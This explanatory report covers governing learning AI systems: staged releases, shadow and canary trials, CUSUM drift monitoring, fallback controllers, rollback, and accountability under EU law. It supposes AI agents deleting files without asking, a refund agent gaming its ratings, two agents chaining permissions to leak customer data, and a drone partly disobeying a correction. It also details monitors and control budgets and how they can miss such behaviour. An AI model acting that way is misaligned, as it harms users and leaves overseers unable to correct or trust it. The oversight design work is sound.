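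This could happen without any agreement. Suppose two stations each sell 1,000 litres a day at a margin of 8 cents a litre and earn €80. If one cuts its price by 2 cents and the other doesn't react, the first might sell 1,400 litres at a margin of 6 cents and earn €84. If the other matches the cut within minutes, the first still sells 1,000 litres and earns only €60. A program that learns from its earnings will stop cutting prices once its rival reacts fast enough.

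The study provides strong evidence that the effect depends on who else has the software, but weaker evidence about the cause. The researchers had to infer the adoption dates and could not inspect the programs to see what the software had learned.

Testing one system at a time would not have revealed the problem. A station that tried the software for a month, next to a rival without it, would have seen no rise in margins. Two rivals can't easily run a joint test, because sharing their pricing plans could break competition law. The software's supplier or a competition authority is better placed to run copies of the program against each other in a simulated market, for at least a simulated year, and check whether prices settle higher than when only one station uses it.

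Joint effects can also arise inside one company. De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, consider a bank whose lending models all pass their own checks while the bank as a whole treats a group of applicants worse. Each model gives an applicant the score

*r* = μ − λ*s* + ε

where μ is the estimated creditworthiness, *s* is the uncertainty for the applicant's group, λ is how heavily the model penalises uncertainty and ε is random error. The check asks only whether applicants with the same score receive the same decision.

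Suppose creditworthiness in two groups follows the same normal distribution, with a mean of 600 and a standard deviation of 50, and the bank lends to anyone scoring at least 600. Applicants in one group have long credit records and lose 10 points for uncertainty, while those in the other have short records and lose 40. If we ignore the random error, the bank approves 42% of the first group and 21% of the second, even though every model passes its check.

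This would happen with a single model too, so it mainly illustrates a check that measures the wrong thing. It becomes an interaction between models if they affect one another's data. For example, people one model rejects have less chance to build a credit record, so the next model's predictions about them are also uncertain.

De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues distinguish six ways in which individually acceptable parts can form an unacceptable system. One that matters for software agents is a chain of permissions. For example, one coding agent might be allowed to read customer records and another to publish web pages. If an update lets them exchange messages, the first could send a customer's details to the second, which could publish them, even though each agent used only its own permissions. A company should therefore check what its agents can do together whenever an update gives them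 a new way to communicate.

### More interactions than anyone can check

The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of parts. A system with *n* parts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so one with 20 parts has 190 pairs, as well as 1,140 groups of three and over a million combinations in all. Checking pairs isn't always enough. Waymo's fault occurred only when the new predictor, the older feature and a stopped school bus were all present.

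If each of the 20 parts can be in its old or new version, testers need only eight well-chosen tests to try every pair of versions together. These tests may still miss a fault that appears only when three particular versions run together, and each test has to include the right scenes. A company that releases every five hours can't wait for 20 owners to reply each time. It could keep the map up to date, analyse only the links that an update touches and save the full exercise for major changes.

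These effects are hard to check by mathematical proof. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues cite a result about group decisions made in sequence. Determining whether such decisions could lead to an outcome for which no individual is responsible is Π₃-complete, which very probably makes it impractical for large systems. The result concerns responsibility rather than physical safety, but it is a reason for caution about relying on exhaustive checks.

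Designers can also make some interactions harmless. A fixed rule that no feature may move the car while a school bus's signals are active would apply however the predictor and the older feature interacted. But the rule depends on the car recognising the signals, and in January 2026 the car relied on a person's answer about them, which was wrong. A safer version would let a remote assistant keep the car waiting but require a second person to confirm that it may go, though this would lengthen delays.

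There is little evidence that cross-domain analysis prevents accidents. Leveson and Thomas report that STPA found all the causes that older techniques found, and many more. Their comparisons count the problems analysts wrote down, and a longer list doesn't necessarily lead to fewer accidents. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues tested parts of their proposal only in simulations they built for the purpose, and don't claim that it works in a real bank.

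An organisation could test its analysts with past updates. Suppose it shows them 100 updates, ten of which later caused trouble through an interaction, and asks which they would have held back. If they pick eight of the ten harmful updates but also 60 of the 90 harmless ones, they have done little better than chance, because picking 68 at random would catch about seven of the ten. The analysts must not know how the updates turned out, so the test could not include Waymo's August release.

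## Releasing in stages, monitoring for drift and rolling back

Even good analysts will miss some interactions, so an organisation should limit how much harm a new version can do before anyone notices. The usual way is to release it in stages. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) describes a typical sequence. The new version is first tested offline. It then goes through shadow running, in which it receives live requests and records what it would do, while only the current version acts. Next, in a canary release, it handles a small share of the real work. It takes over the rest if it stays within preset limits for a set period.

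| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Crashes, delays and odd decisions on live inputs | How people and surroundings respond to the candidate |
| Small share | Real consequences, overrides and complaints | Most rare failures, slow harm, and effects that need many copies |
| Wider release | Rarer failures and some effects of scale | Harm that takes longer to appear than the stage lasts |
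| Full release | Performance with every user and in every place | How the old version would have done, unless some users keep it |

### Deciding without acting

Suppose a company runs its new coding agent in shadow for 10,000 tasks. In 150 of them, the new agent would have deleted files without asking, where the current agent would have asked. Reviewers can start with those 150 and find the problem within hours. They wouldn't find faults that both agents share, because a comparison shows only where the two disagree. The new agent also needs its own copy of each project and must not be able to change anything outside it. Otherwise it could send a customer the same email that the current agent has just sent.

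Shadow running finds some faults that isolated tests miss. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) compared the two methods on updates to robot software. Isolated tests never revealed unstable retrying, which appeared only with live timing. Shadow running also found an average of 17 more cases per run where a candidate departed from the rules. But isolated tests caught every case where a candidate had become worse at recovering from errors, so a company needs both.

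The main weakness of shadow running is that the world responds to the incumbent system, not the one being tested. As with a replayed recording, engineers can judge a shadow robotaxi's decision to change lanes but not the rest of the manoeuvre, because the shadow system doesn't control the car. They also can't see how people would react to the new system. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends shadow running for high-risk language-model features in clinical software, where nobody acts on the outputs at first. This can expose factual errors without endangering patients, but it can't show whether busy doctors would trust a wrong answer.

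### From a small share to everyone

A canary release puts real users at risk, so the limits on it should depend on what the system can do. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) suggests that limiting the release to a small share of traffic may be enough protection for an agent that only summarises documents. An agent that can change records may need to stay in shadow mode or ask for approval before each action. The paper also calls for an explicit condition for stopping the trial and someone with the authority to stop it.

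The same paper says the candidate shouldn't be able to change itself during the trial, because then it would no longer be the version that passed the tests. This matters for any agent that saves memories. If the agent has to keep learning, the company should treat each resulting version as a new candidate or justify a separate procedure for continuous learning.

A small trial limits harm but often misses rare faults. Suppose users give the coding agent 100,000 tasks a day, and the candidate wrongly deletes files in one task out of 10,000. If the candidate gets 1% of tasks, it handles 7,000 in a week and has a 50% chance of making no wrong deletions. If it gets 10%, it handles 70,000 and makes about seven wrong deletions, so the company will almost certainly see the fault. An immediate full release would cause about ten wrong deletions a day.

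The company should set the criteria for widening the release before the trial starts, as Waymo does with its targets. It might require at least seven days, so that the trial includes a weekend, and 7,000 tasks with no wrong deletions and no clear rise in overrides. It should choose the users at random, because volunteers may be unusually skilled or forgiving. Even a well-run trial can miss effects that appear only when many copies are in use, such as the rise in German petrol margins when competing stations all adopted pricing software.

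A company that releases a new version every five hours can't give each one a week-long trial, but it can restrict what new versions may do. For example, it could let them edit code that a programmer will review, and give access to customers' production databases only to versions that have completed a week's trial.

### What to watch after release

No trial lasts long enough to replace monitoring, and monitoring practice is immature. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, draws on three workshops and 87 papers. Participants said that standards were lacking, that it was uncertain what to measure, and that thresholds were needed to trigger a review. Some said it was unclear what to do when a monitor found an anomaly. The report collects difficulties and opinions, so it doesn't show which monitoring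 methods work best.

For a coding agent, a company could track five kinds of signal:

| Signal | Example of a warning | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | More requests in an unfamiliar programming language | Worse behaviour on familiar requests |
| Actions | Fewer questions before deletions | Whether the change is good or bad |
| Outcomes | More users restoring deleted files | Harm that appears months later |
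| Overrides | Users stopping the agent more often | Users who have stopped checking |
| Complaints | Reports of lost work | People who leave, or who don't know the agent was responsible |

None of these is reliable alone. Participants in the NIST workshops warned that people tend to ignore automated surveys unless they are unhappy. Operators may also override a system less often because they have lost the skill to notice its mistakes, and the Pentagon toolkit published by Tradewind AI lists this loss of skill as something to monitor separately.

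Outcomes are the most direct evidence, but they often arrive late. Suppose a bank counts a loan as a default after three missed monthly payments. If an update in January makes its lending model worse, the first defaults appear in April or May, after the bank has spent at least three months lending with the worse model. Recent loans also look safer than old ones because they have had less time to fail, so the bank should compare model versions on loans of the same age. In the meantime, it can watch for first missed payments, although some people who miss one payment soon catch up.

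Inputs can be monitored immediately, but *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out that this gives no signal of concept drift if the inputs look the same. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) demonstrated this by changing how strongly one input was linked to the outcome in simulated data. The classifier's precision, the share of its positive predictions that were correct, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, but three kinds of input monitor gave no reliable alarm.

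If a bad update makes a coding agent stop asking before it deletes files, users' requests will look the same as before, so the company has to monitor the agent's actions. Companies that rent a model from someone else need to monitor the model's behaviour even when they have changed nothing themselves. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports that in March 2023, developers using GPT-4 found that it followed instructions differently and wrote code in a different style, although OpenAI had announced no update. Forum posts revealed the change about a week after it began, and no monitoring alert had fired.

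Regulators haven't settled how much monitoring to require. FDA's *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* describes research on detecting changes in medical devices' inputs and outputs. When the agency asked for comments on the subject, industry groups urged it to rely on existing controls, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. Controls that depend on complaints and injury reports are useful for sudden failures, but a slow loss of accuracy may produce few of either.

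### A cumulative sum chart

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart detects small, lasting changes by adding up deviations that would look unremarkable on any single day. As *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) explains, Page proposed the method in 1954, and factories use it for quality control. To detect a rise, the chart calculates

*S*ᵢ = max(0, *S*ᵢ₋₁ + *x*ᵢ − μ₀ − *K*)

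Here *x*ᵢ is the measurement on day *i* and μ₀ is its normal average. The allowance *K* keeps ordinary variation from accumulating, and the chart raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a threshold *H*.

Suppose users normally override the coding agent 20 times per 1,000 tasks, with a standard deviation σ of 4 from day to day. The company wants to detect a rise of 4, so it sets *K* to half of that, which is 2. Each day it adds the number of overrides to *S* and subtracts 22. On day 7, an update raises the true average to 25:

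| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 19 | 27 | 26 | 18 | 20 | 17 | 26 | 24 | 27 | 23 | 28 | 25 |
| *S* | 0 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 11 | 12 | 18 | 21 |

With *H* at 8, the chart gives a false alarm on day 3 and detects the real change on day 9. With *H* at 16, or 4σ, it gives no false alarm but doesn't detect the change until day 11. A simpler rule that reacted only to a day more than three standard deviations above normal would have needed 33 overrides in one day, and would have missed the change.

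Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, in *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points*, measured this trade-off in simulations. A model's average performance score fell from 0.86 to 0.83, with a daily standard deviation of 0.05:

| *H* | *K* | Average delay in detecting the fall | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4σ | 0.6σ | 26.5 days | 404 days |
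| 5σ | 0.6σ | 37 days | 1,251 days |
| 4σ | 1σ | 184 days | 8,197 days |
| 5σ | 1σ | 424 days | 62,519 days |

The chart in the last row gives only one false alarm in 171 years, but it takes over a year to detect the fall because the allowance, *K*, is too large. The score dropped by 0.6σ, so with *K* at 1σ the sum tends to shrink even after the drop, and it reaches the threshold only through a run of unusually bad days. The standard advice, given by Bourazas (2026) in *Statistical Process Control*, is to set *K* to half the change one wants to detect.

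Here that would be 0.3σ, which would save only a few days for the same rate of false alarms. Measuring performance on four times as many cases a day would help much more. If the daily variation comes from sampling, σ would halve, and the delay with the settings in the first row would be about a week, according to a standard approximation.

The researchers also tested the chart on a program that looks for cancer in mammograms. The chart detected a change about three days after they began smoothing the images with a filter. The program's specificity had risen from 0.837 to 0.876, but this measurement covered only patients without cancer, and a filter that removes detail could also hide tumours. An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, whether the measured performance has improved or worsened.

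False alarms become more frequent as a company adds charts. One chart with a false alarm every 404 days is manageable, but 50 unrelated charts like it would give one about every eight days. Engineers who keep investigating alarms and finding nothing will start to ignore them. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) proposes a method meant to raise an alarm only for shifts that make performance much worse, while limiting the rate of false alarms.

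### Detectors that fail silently

A detector that never raises an alarm may be broken or badly set. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, ran five common drift detectors on census data over simulated months. One, MMD, almost never gave a false alarm, but with its default settings it almost never detected real drift either. The population stability index (PSI), which compares histograms, raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 records, although nothing had changed. Random variation in a batch that small gives an average PSI of about 0.18, close to the alarm threshold of 0.2. With 200 records, PSI gave a false alarm on fewer than two days a month.

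Monitor settings that work in one place may not work in another. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) used CUSUM charts to look for growing differences in a medical model's errors between groups of patients. In their synthetic data, false alarms and missed changes depended much more on the sample of patients than on the disease. A hospital therefore can't safely copy another's threshold, and it needs a stable period long enough to measure its own normal variation. In *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026), short calibration was one reason a CUSUM monitor missed its promised false-alarm rate.

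Roy and colleagues also tested a tool for diagnosing why a model's errors differed between groups. It diagnosed all 144 controlled cases correctly. But when the researchers gave it the wrong data columns to examine, it diagnosed none of 48 cases correctly and gave no warning.

Many companies now use a language model to judge another system's outputs, and the judge can change too. *MOSS* (2026), which describes a monitor for search and recommendation systems, warns that a supplier may replace the model behind a judge without notice. After each run, the monitor therefore records the judge's identity, average scores and alert rate, and compares them with earlier runs. These records can't always show whether the judge or the system has changed. A company could find out by giving the judge the same few hundred human-scored examples every week.

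Monitors benefit from shadow running as well. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor that checked an agent's output for signs of fabrication. On its first day in shadow, it mistook repeated star ratings for such a sign. The developers fixed this the same day, and the monitor then ran for 26 days without an alarm. That alone would be weak evidence that it worked, but the corrected monitor also still passed all six of its offline defence tests. Any company can test its monitors in a similar way by regularly feeding them a known fault and checking that the alarm reaches a person.

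Frequent updates make monitoring harder still. One participant in the NIST workshops asked how a tighter loop between monitoring and intervention affects drift monitoring, and Rao and colleagues list this among the unsolved difficulties. One effect is that a company that releases every five hours has only five hours of data on each version. It should therefore keep one chart running across releases, with a baseline from the reference version.

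### When the learned policy leaves its bounds

Monitoring over days is too slow to stop a drone that is about to hit someone, so engineers pair the learned policy with a simpler controller in a Simplex architecture. The learned policy is in charge while the system is in a safe state. A small piece of fixed code monitors how close the system is to the edge of its safe states, and switches to the simple controller while that controller can still bring the system back to safety. The simple controller does the job less well, but engineers can analyse it thoroughly.

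The difficult part is deciding when to switch. Take the inspection drone that must stay 30 metres from people. If it flies at speed *v*, needs *t* seconds to react and brakes at rate *a*, the simple controller has to take over at a distance of

*D* = 30 + *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

At 10 m/s, with a half-second delay and braking of 4 m/s², *D* is 47.5 metres. If an update to the route planner raises the speed to 14 m/s, the drone needs 61.5 metres. If nobody changes *D*, the drone will stop only 16 metres from the person. The protection fails even though the 30-metre rule and the simple controller are unchanged. The code should therefore calculate *D* from the current speed, with extra room for wind and for people walking towards the drone.

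*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends specifying the signal, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who may resolve the event for each condition a monitor checks. The most urgent protection must run on the machine itself, because a remote monitor cannot intervene when the connection fails. Frequent interventions are also a warning sign. If the simple controller used to take over once a week and now does so every day, the drone's safety margin is probably shrinking, even though it has hit nobody.

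Software agents can fall back too. Alenezi mentions fixed rules, stored responses and simpler models as substitutes when a model's output goes outside its limits. For the coding agent, a sensible fallback is to keep reading and proposing changes but stop making them. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that help run computer networks, found fairly strong evidence for agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much less complete evidence for agents that change configurations or act on their own.

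### Why permissions should return slowly

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher writing for the Modern War Institute, argues that systems should lose permissions immediately and regain them deliberately. Oktenli gives the example of a loitering munition, a weapon that circles until it finds a target. When jamming disrupts its navigation, it correctly loses permission to attack. If the software restores permission as soon as one clean position reading crosses the threshold, the weapon may repeatedly lose and regain permission as conditions fluctuate.

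An enemy could exploit this by jamming the weapon for nine seconds out of every ten. If permission returns with the first clean reading, the weapon can attack for a tenth of the time, at moments the enemy chooses. If the weapon needs 30 seconds of clean readings, it can't attack at all while the jamming continues.

Under this rule, the enemy can protect itself by jamming continuously. Because recovery is slow, even a short burst every 25 seconds would be enough. Oktenli responds that the weapon should lose only the permissions that depended on the failed evidence. It could still navigate, follow a target or relay data, and might keep permission to attack some targets that several independent sensors confirm. This reduces the protection that jamming gives the enemy but doesn't remove it, because a weapon that can only follow a tank cannot destroy it.

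How long to wait depends on which mistake is worse. Near civilians, a long wait is clearly right. But if a system that shoots down incoming missiles waits 30 seconds, the people it protects might be killed, and Oktenli accepts that the rule should vary. The essay reports no trials, but it suggests a useful one in which testers attack the weapon's sensors and plot its permissions over time to see whether any return too early.

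The argument applies well to the coding agent, where waiting does little harm. One wrong deletion would end the agent's permission to delete files. Before the agent could regain it, the developers would have to find the cause, and a person would then have to approve each of the next 300 deletions. If all 300 were correct, the error rate would probably be below 1%. Oktenli also wants a restored permission to depend on the evidence for restoring it, so if the company changed the agent's model or tools during those 300 deletions, the count would start again.

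### Going back to an earlier version

When limiting the new version isn't enough, the organisation can roll it back, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. This works only if the old version still runs. Alenezi argues that organisations should roll back the whole configuration, including data definitions and prompts, because old weights can fail when the rest of the system has changed. If the electricity company has started resizing photographs for its new crack detector, the old detector will receive images unlike those it trained on. Rehearsing the rollback is the only good way to find such problems, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises against full release until engineers have tested both rollback and monitoring.

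A learning system needs more than its old files. Consider the customer-service agent that learned to grant unreasonable refunds because they earned good ratings. Its company should take these steps in order:

1. Stop all learning, so that the loop doesn't train the restored version on the bad version's records.
2. Restore the earlier configuration and check that it is the one now answering customers.
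3. Remove the memories that the bad version saved, and any lessons or training examples derived from them.
4. Find and repair the harm already done.
5. Restart learning only after someone has found and fixed the cause.

Skipping the third step could undo the second, because the restored agent would read the same memories. Returning the whole memory to an earlier snapshot is the safest way to clear it, but also deletes useful lessons. Removing only the entries labelled with the bad version keeps more of those lessons, as long as the company has labelled everything correctly. Either way, the company should keep a sealed copy of the uncleared memory for the investigation.

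Rollback also can't recover the money. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* recommends recording exactly which versions were running, when the trial began and ended, how much work the candidate handled, why the company rolled it back and what it did to compensate. Without the versions, dates and amount of work, the company might not know which refunds to check.

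Sometimes the old version is no longer safe to return to. It may have a security hole that the new one closed, or the world may have changed. Waymo dealt with its school-bus fault by releasing a fix, which was probably quicker than separating the fault from everything else in the August update. An organisation can prepare to choose between rolling back and releasing a fix by running the old version in shadow for some weeks after each release, to see how well it would do now. This takes extra computing power, and as in any shadow test, the world is responding to the live version rather than the one being tested.

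Suppose an army retrains its drones' recognition software after the enemy adopts new camouflage, and the new version starts mistaking civilian lorries for military ones. Shadow records show that the old version, which used to find 90% of enemy vehicles, would now find 55%. Rolling back would mean missing almost half the enemy vehicles, but civilians may die if the army keeps the new version. The army should use neither version to select targets. The drones can still film, and soldiers can identify the vehicles themselves until a corrected version has gone through every release stage from the beginning.

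## Assigning accountability for what the system learns

When a retrained drone mistakes civilian lorries for military ones and kills people, withdrawing it leaves open who should answer for the deaths. The officer who sent the drone didn't teach it the mistake, and the developers who retrained it meant to improve it. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody can fairly be blamed in such cases.

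People usually hold the operator responsible when a machine works as specified, and sometimes the manufacturer when it doesn't, as *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) explains. But a learning machine picks up behaviour that neither of them chose. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) sets out the argument that it is hard to hold the manufacturer responsible because it lacks control over what the machine learns. On this argument, society must either ban the machine or accept a "responsibility gap", in which no one is responsible for what it does. The paper extends this to AI agents, whose users can't predict what they will do because errors or a stranger's hidden instructions may divert the agents from the prompt.

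### How much of the gap is real

People can be responsible for harm they couldn't have predicted, although the argument assumes otherwise. A haulage firm that skips brake checks can't predict which lorry will crash, but it is still to blame for the crash. People also choose a learning system's data and reward, and when to release it. A company that releases a retrained chatbot without checking that it still refuses harmful requests is ignoring a known danger.

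Some harm is still nobody's fault, such as the first deaths in Kwik's example of drones that misidentify people in traditional clothing. But once reports of the problem arrive, commanders who ignore them are responsible for the harm that follows.

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) describes a debate between "fatalists", who think the gap can't be closed, and "deflationists", who think existing institutions can cope with it. They disagree partly because "responsibility" has several meanings. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish four: deserving blame, explaining oneself to the people affected, explaining oneself to the public, and working to prevent harm. Blame depends on what a person could have foreseen, but an organisation can assign the other three before anything goes wrong, even for harm that nobody can foresee. The philosopher Trystan Goetze argues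 that people can owe something for harm they aren't to blame for, much as a parent apologises and pays when a child breaks a neighbour's window.

In large organisations, the "many hands" problem is often a bigger obstacle to accountability than unpredictability. The problem is that so many people contributed to a bad outcome that no individual is clearly responsible. Suppose a coding agent deletes a customer's files. One person chose the agent's reward, a second gathered the data, a third wrote the tests and a fourth released it. Each can truthfully say that the others could have prevented the deletion. This can happen even when the harm was easy to foresee, and the remedy is to name an owner for each decision beforehand.

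### Why blame lands on the operator

When no one is clearly at fault, people may still want someone to punish. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish warned that blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it.

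In 2018 an Uber test car driving itself killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and found no basis for charging the company. The driver had been looking away from the road and deserved some of the blame. But Uber had designed a job in which one person had to watch a car that nearly always drove itself, and people are bad at that kind of monitoring.

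Learning loops add to the danger because an update can change the system without the operator knowing. A nurse who has learned when to trust one version of a sepsis alert may misjudge the next. Blame could also easily fall on the Waymo remote assistant who gave a car the wrong answer about a school bus.

One way to check whether an operator deserves blame is to put other trained operators in the same position. Suppose 20 of them see the same screen for the same number of seconds, and 12 make the same mistake. Replacing the original operator would have made little difference, so whoever approved the screen or the update should answer for the accident. If only one of the 20 makes the mistake, the original operator's conduct should be examined more closely. The test probably makes the design look better than it is, because people pay more attention when they know they are being tested.

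### An owner for every decision

An owner can fairly answer for a decision only with the power to make it differently and the information to make it well. The owner should also leave a record that others can check. For the company that runs the coding agent, the arrangement might be:

| Decision | Owner | Power | Information | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Product director | Change the reward and the limits | What the reward encourages, and users' complaints | Dated aims, limits and reward, with reasons |
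| Data | Data manager | Refuse any source | Where each batch came from and which version shaped it | Batches accepted and refused |
| Approval | Release manager | Reject a candidate or send it back | Results of tests, red teaming and reviews, including objections | Signed decision, with the version, evidence and conditions |
| Fielding | Operations manager | Decide who gets the agent and what it may do | The conditions that the tests covered | Versions, users and permissions by date |
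| Override | The user | Interrupt the agent in time to matter | What the agent is about to do, and what the last update changed | Time, reason and effect |
| Stopping | Engineer on duty | Halt the agent and its learning without asking anyone | Alarms and complaints as they arrive | Time, trigger and extent |
| Restarting learning | Safety lead from outside the development team | Refuse to restart | The cause, the fix and the tests of the fix | Signed finding, with conditions |

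The owner should be a named person with a deputy. When somebody new takes the job, they should sign for the decisions still in force, or an update could outlast everyone who remembers why the company approved it.

The records should include rejected alternatives and objections, because a bare signature shows who decided but not what that person knew. Developers shouldn't be able to edit the records afterwards. Keeping them takes time, so a routine update might need only a form that software fills in, while a major one needs a written explanation.

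Owners also need people to check them. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models has providers divide the management of the most serious risks into four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Roughly, senior leaders supervise, managers own the risks their work creates, a risk team supports and monitors them, and auditors check that the arrangement works. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) adds that these people must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Without enough computing power to run old versions of the agent, for example, a safety lead can't find out which update caused a problem.

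A company with six employees can't fill all these posts separately. One person can hold several, as long as nobody approves their own update or decides alone that their own fix is good enough to restart learning.

### When the loop approves its own updates

A company that releases a new version every five hours will probably let software approve most releases. Whoever authorised the change envelope is then accountable for every update inside it, because that person chose which changes could skip human approval and which tests they had to pass.

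This may seem harsh, since the person never saw the update that did the damage. But they could have estimated how many bad updates to expect. Suppose 2% of candidates have a serious fault, and the automatic tests catch 95% of the faulty ones. Out of 1,750 candidates a year, 35 are faulty and about 1.75 of those get through. The chance of at least one bad release in the year is

1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.05)¹⁷⁵⁰ ≈ 83%

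Anyone who has seen these figures before signing the envelope can't later call a bad release unforeseeable. This is also a good reply to Matthias, because a person can be responsible for accepting a failure rate without being able to predict any particular failure. The company can estimate the 95% by planting faults in candidates, and the 2% from past updates.

The signer's responsibility has limits. A developer who disguises a major change as a routine one is responsible for that, and so is an engineer who switches off a required test. The signer must be able to narrow or withdraw the envelope at any time. The approval should also expire, perhaps every three months, so that somebody has to look at the results before renewing it.

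### Dividing the duties in an army

Annett and Giordano want human operators, system designers and mission commanders to form a "full accountability chain" for military AI. A continuous archive would record what the system did, how it reached its decisions and what the operators told it. They say the chain must work "without ambiguity during review", but they don't explain how reviewers should divide responsibility when operators, designers and commanders all contributed to a mistake.

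Annett and Giordano give part of an answer in their later essay. They argue that as a system becomes more autonomous, human authority moves from the moment of action to design and authorisation. They warn that responsibility can then become diffuse, and they expect "attribution gaps" at the highest level of autonomy. Accountability should therefore move in the same direction as authority. A field supervisor with two seconds to stop a drone had much less authority over its behaviour than the people who approved its training.

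A more detailed division comes from Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, who assigns duties to five kinds of institution: developers, procurement agencies, commanders, national regulators and international bodies. Sahoo divides up each safeguard separately. One safeguard is an irreversibility budget, which limits how much an agent may do that nobody can undo. Each action *a* has a score ι(*a*) from 0, for fully reversible, to 1, for fully irreversible. The agent must stop and ask for permission when

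Σ ι(*a*ⱼ) ≥ *B*

where *B* is the budget for the mission. Developers build the scoring into the agent, procurement agencies check that the scores are accurate and that the agent can't bypass the limit, commanders choose *B*, and regulators set minimum standards for scoring.

This makes it fairly easy to assign responsibility for some failures. Suppose the developers give a permanent deletion a score of 0.1 when it should be 1, and the commander sets a budget of 5. The agent can make 50 permanent deletions before it has to stop, although the commander meant to allow only five. The developers are responsible for the wrong score, and the procurement agency is responsible for failing to notice it. Under a general rule that commanders are responsible for their systems, the commander might have been blamed.

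Sahoo also requires a review whenever a control score falls below 0.6. The score is the lowest of six measures, which include how far the agent obeys corrections and how closely its beliefs match the operator's. Reviewers reconstruct events, find the causes, decide which institution is accountable and change the rules.

In Sahoo's invented example, an enemy feeds false sensor data to eight surveillance drones. The commander tells them to ignore a false target, but one drone moves only 40% of its sensor time away from it. The control score falls to 0.58, which triggers a review. The reviewers trace the problem to the enemy's data, find that the certification threshold for obeying corrections was too lenient, and update the procurement agency's tests. But the example doesn't include a decision on which institution is accountable for the lenient threshold, although the procedure requires one.

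The trigger can also miss serious disobedience. The drone's disobedience lowered the obedience measure only to 0.67. The combined score fell below 0.6 because of the gap between the drones' beliefs and the operator's. If the measure of that gap had stayed at 0.64, where it was five minutes earlier, a drone could have ignored most of an order without triggering a mandatory review. An army should therefore review any serious failure to obey an order, whatever the combined score.

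Sahoo's division is more useful to an investigator because it includes the institutions that buy and regulate a weapon and gives each a specific task. It would also let civilian overseers learn that an incident happened and who was accountable, while the technical details stayed classified. But neither scheme names a person who approves a retrained version, and nobody has tried either on a real incident. An army that retrains its drones would have to add people responsible for the data and for each release.

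### Who takes on the provider's duties in Europe

The EU AI Act gives most duties to the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and fewer to the deployer, which uses it. Nannini and colleagues point out that an agent built on another company's model involves two sets of provider duties, one for the model and one for the agent. The deployer may be a third company.

Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's duties for a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system or makes a substantial modification, which is broadly an unplanned change that affects compliance or the intended purpose. It also takes on those duties if it changes the purpose of another system in a way that makes it high-risk. The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but usually still has to supply information and technical access.

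When a recruitment firm buys software that ranks job applicants, the maker remains the provider if the software learns from the firm's choices in a way the maker planned and documented. If the firm retrains the software on ten years of its own hiring decisions without the maker's involvement, the firm may well become the provider. It would then need technical documentation and a conformity assessment, which few recruitment firms could produce alone. Between these cases, the firm's feedback may gradually move the software outside the maker's plan, and the two companies should agree in their contract who watches for this.

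### Liability for learning after sale

The AI Act sets duties but doesn't provide compensation for people who suffer harm. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) does, for some kinds of harm. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The law firm Covington (2025) notes that the directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products regardless of fault and now covers AI and other software.

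Article 7 of the directive requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale when they decide whether it is defective. The introductory recitals add that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This contradicts Matthias's conclusion, at least on compensation.

Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, explains that a manufacturer can be liable for a faulty update or a missing security update for as long as it controls the software. A business that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control can become liable as if it had made the product.

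The development risk defence still leaves a small responsibility gap, because a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge wasn't advanced enough to reveal the defect. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that countries may depart from this rule. Finland will continue to exclude the defence, while Germany keeps it for most products. A manufacturer might therefore be liable in Finland but not in Germany for the same unforeseeable behaviour.

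The directive covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property and to data in private use. It doesn't cover purely financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses their AI agents cause. If a coding agent deleted a company's business files, the company would also have to rely on its contract or on other law.

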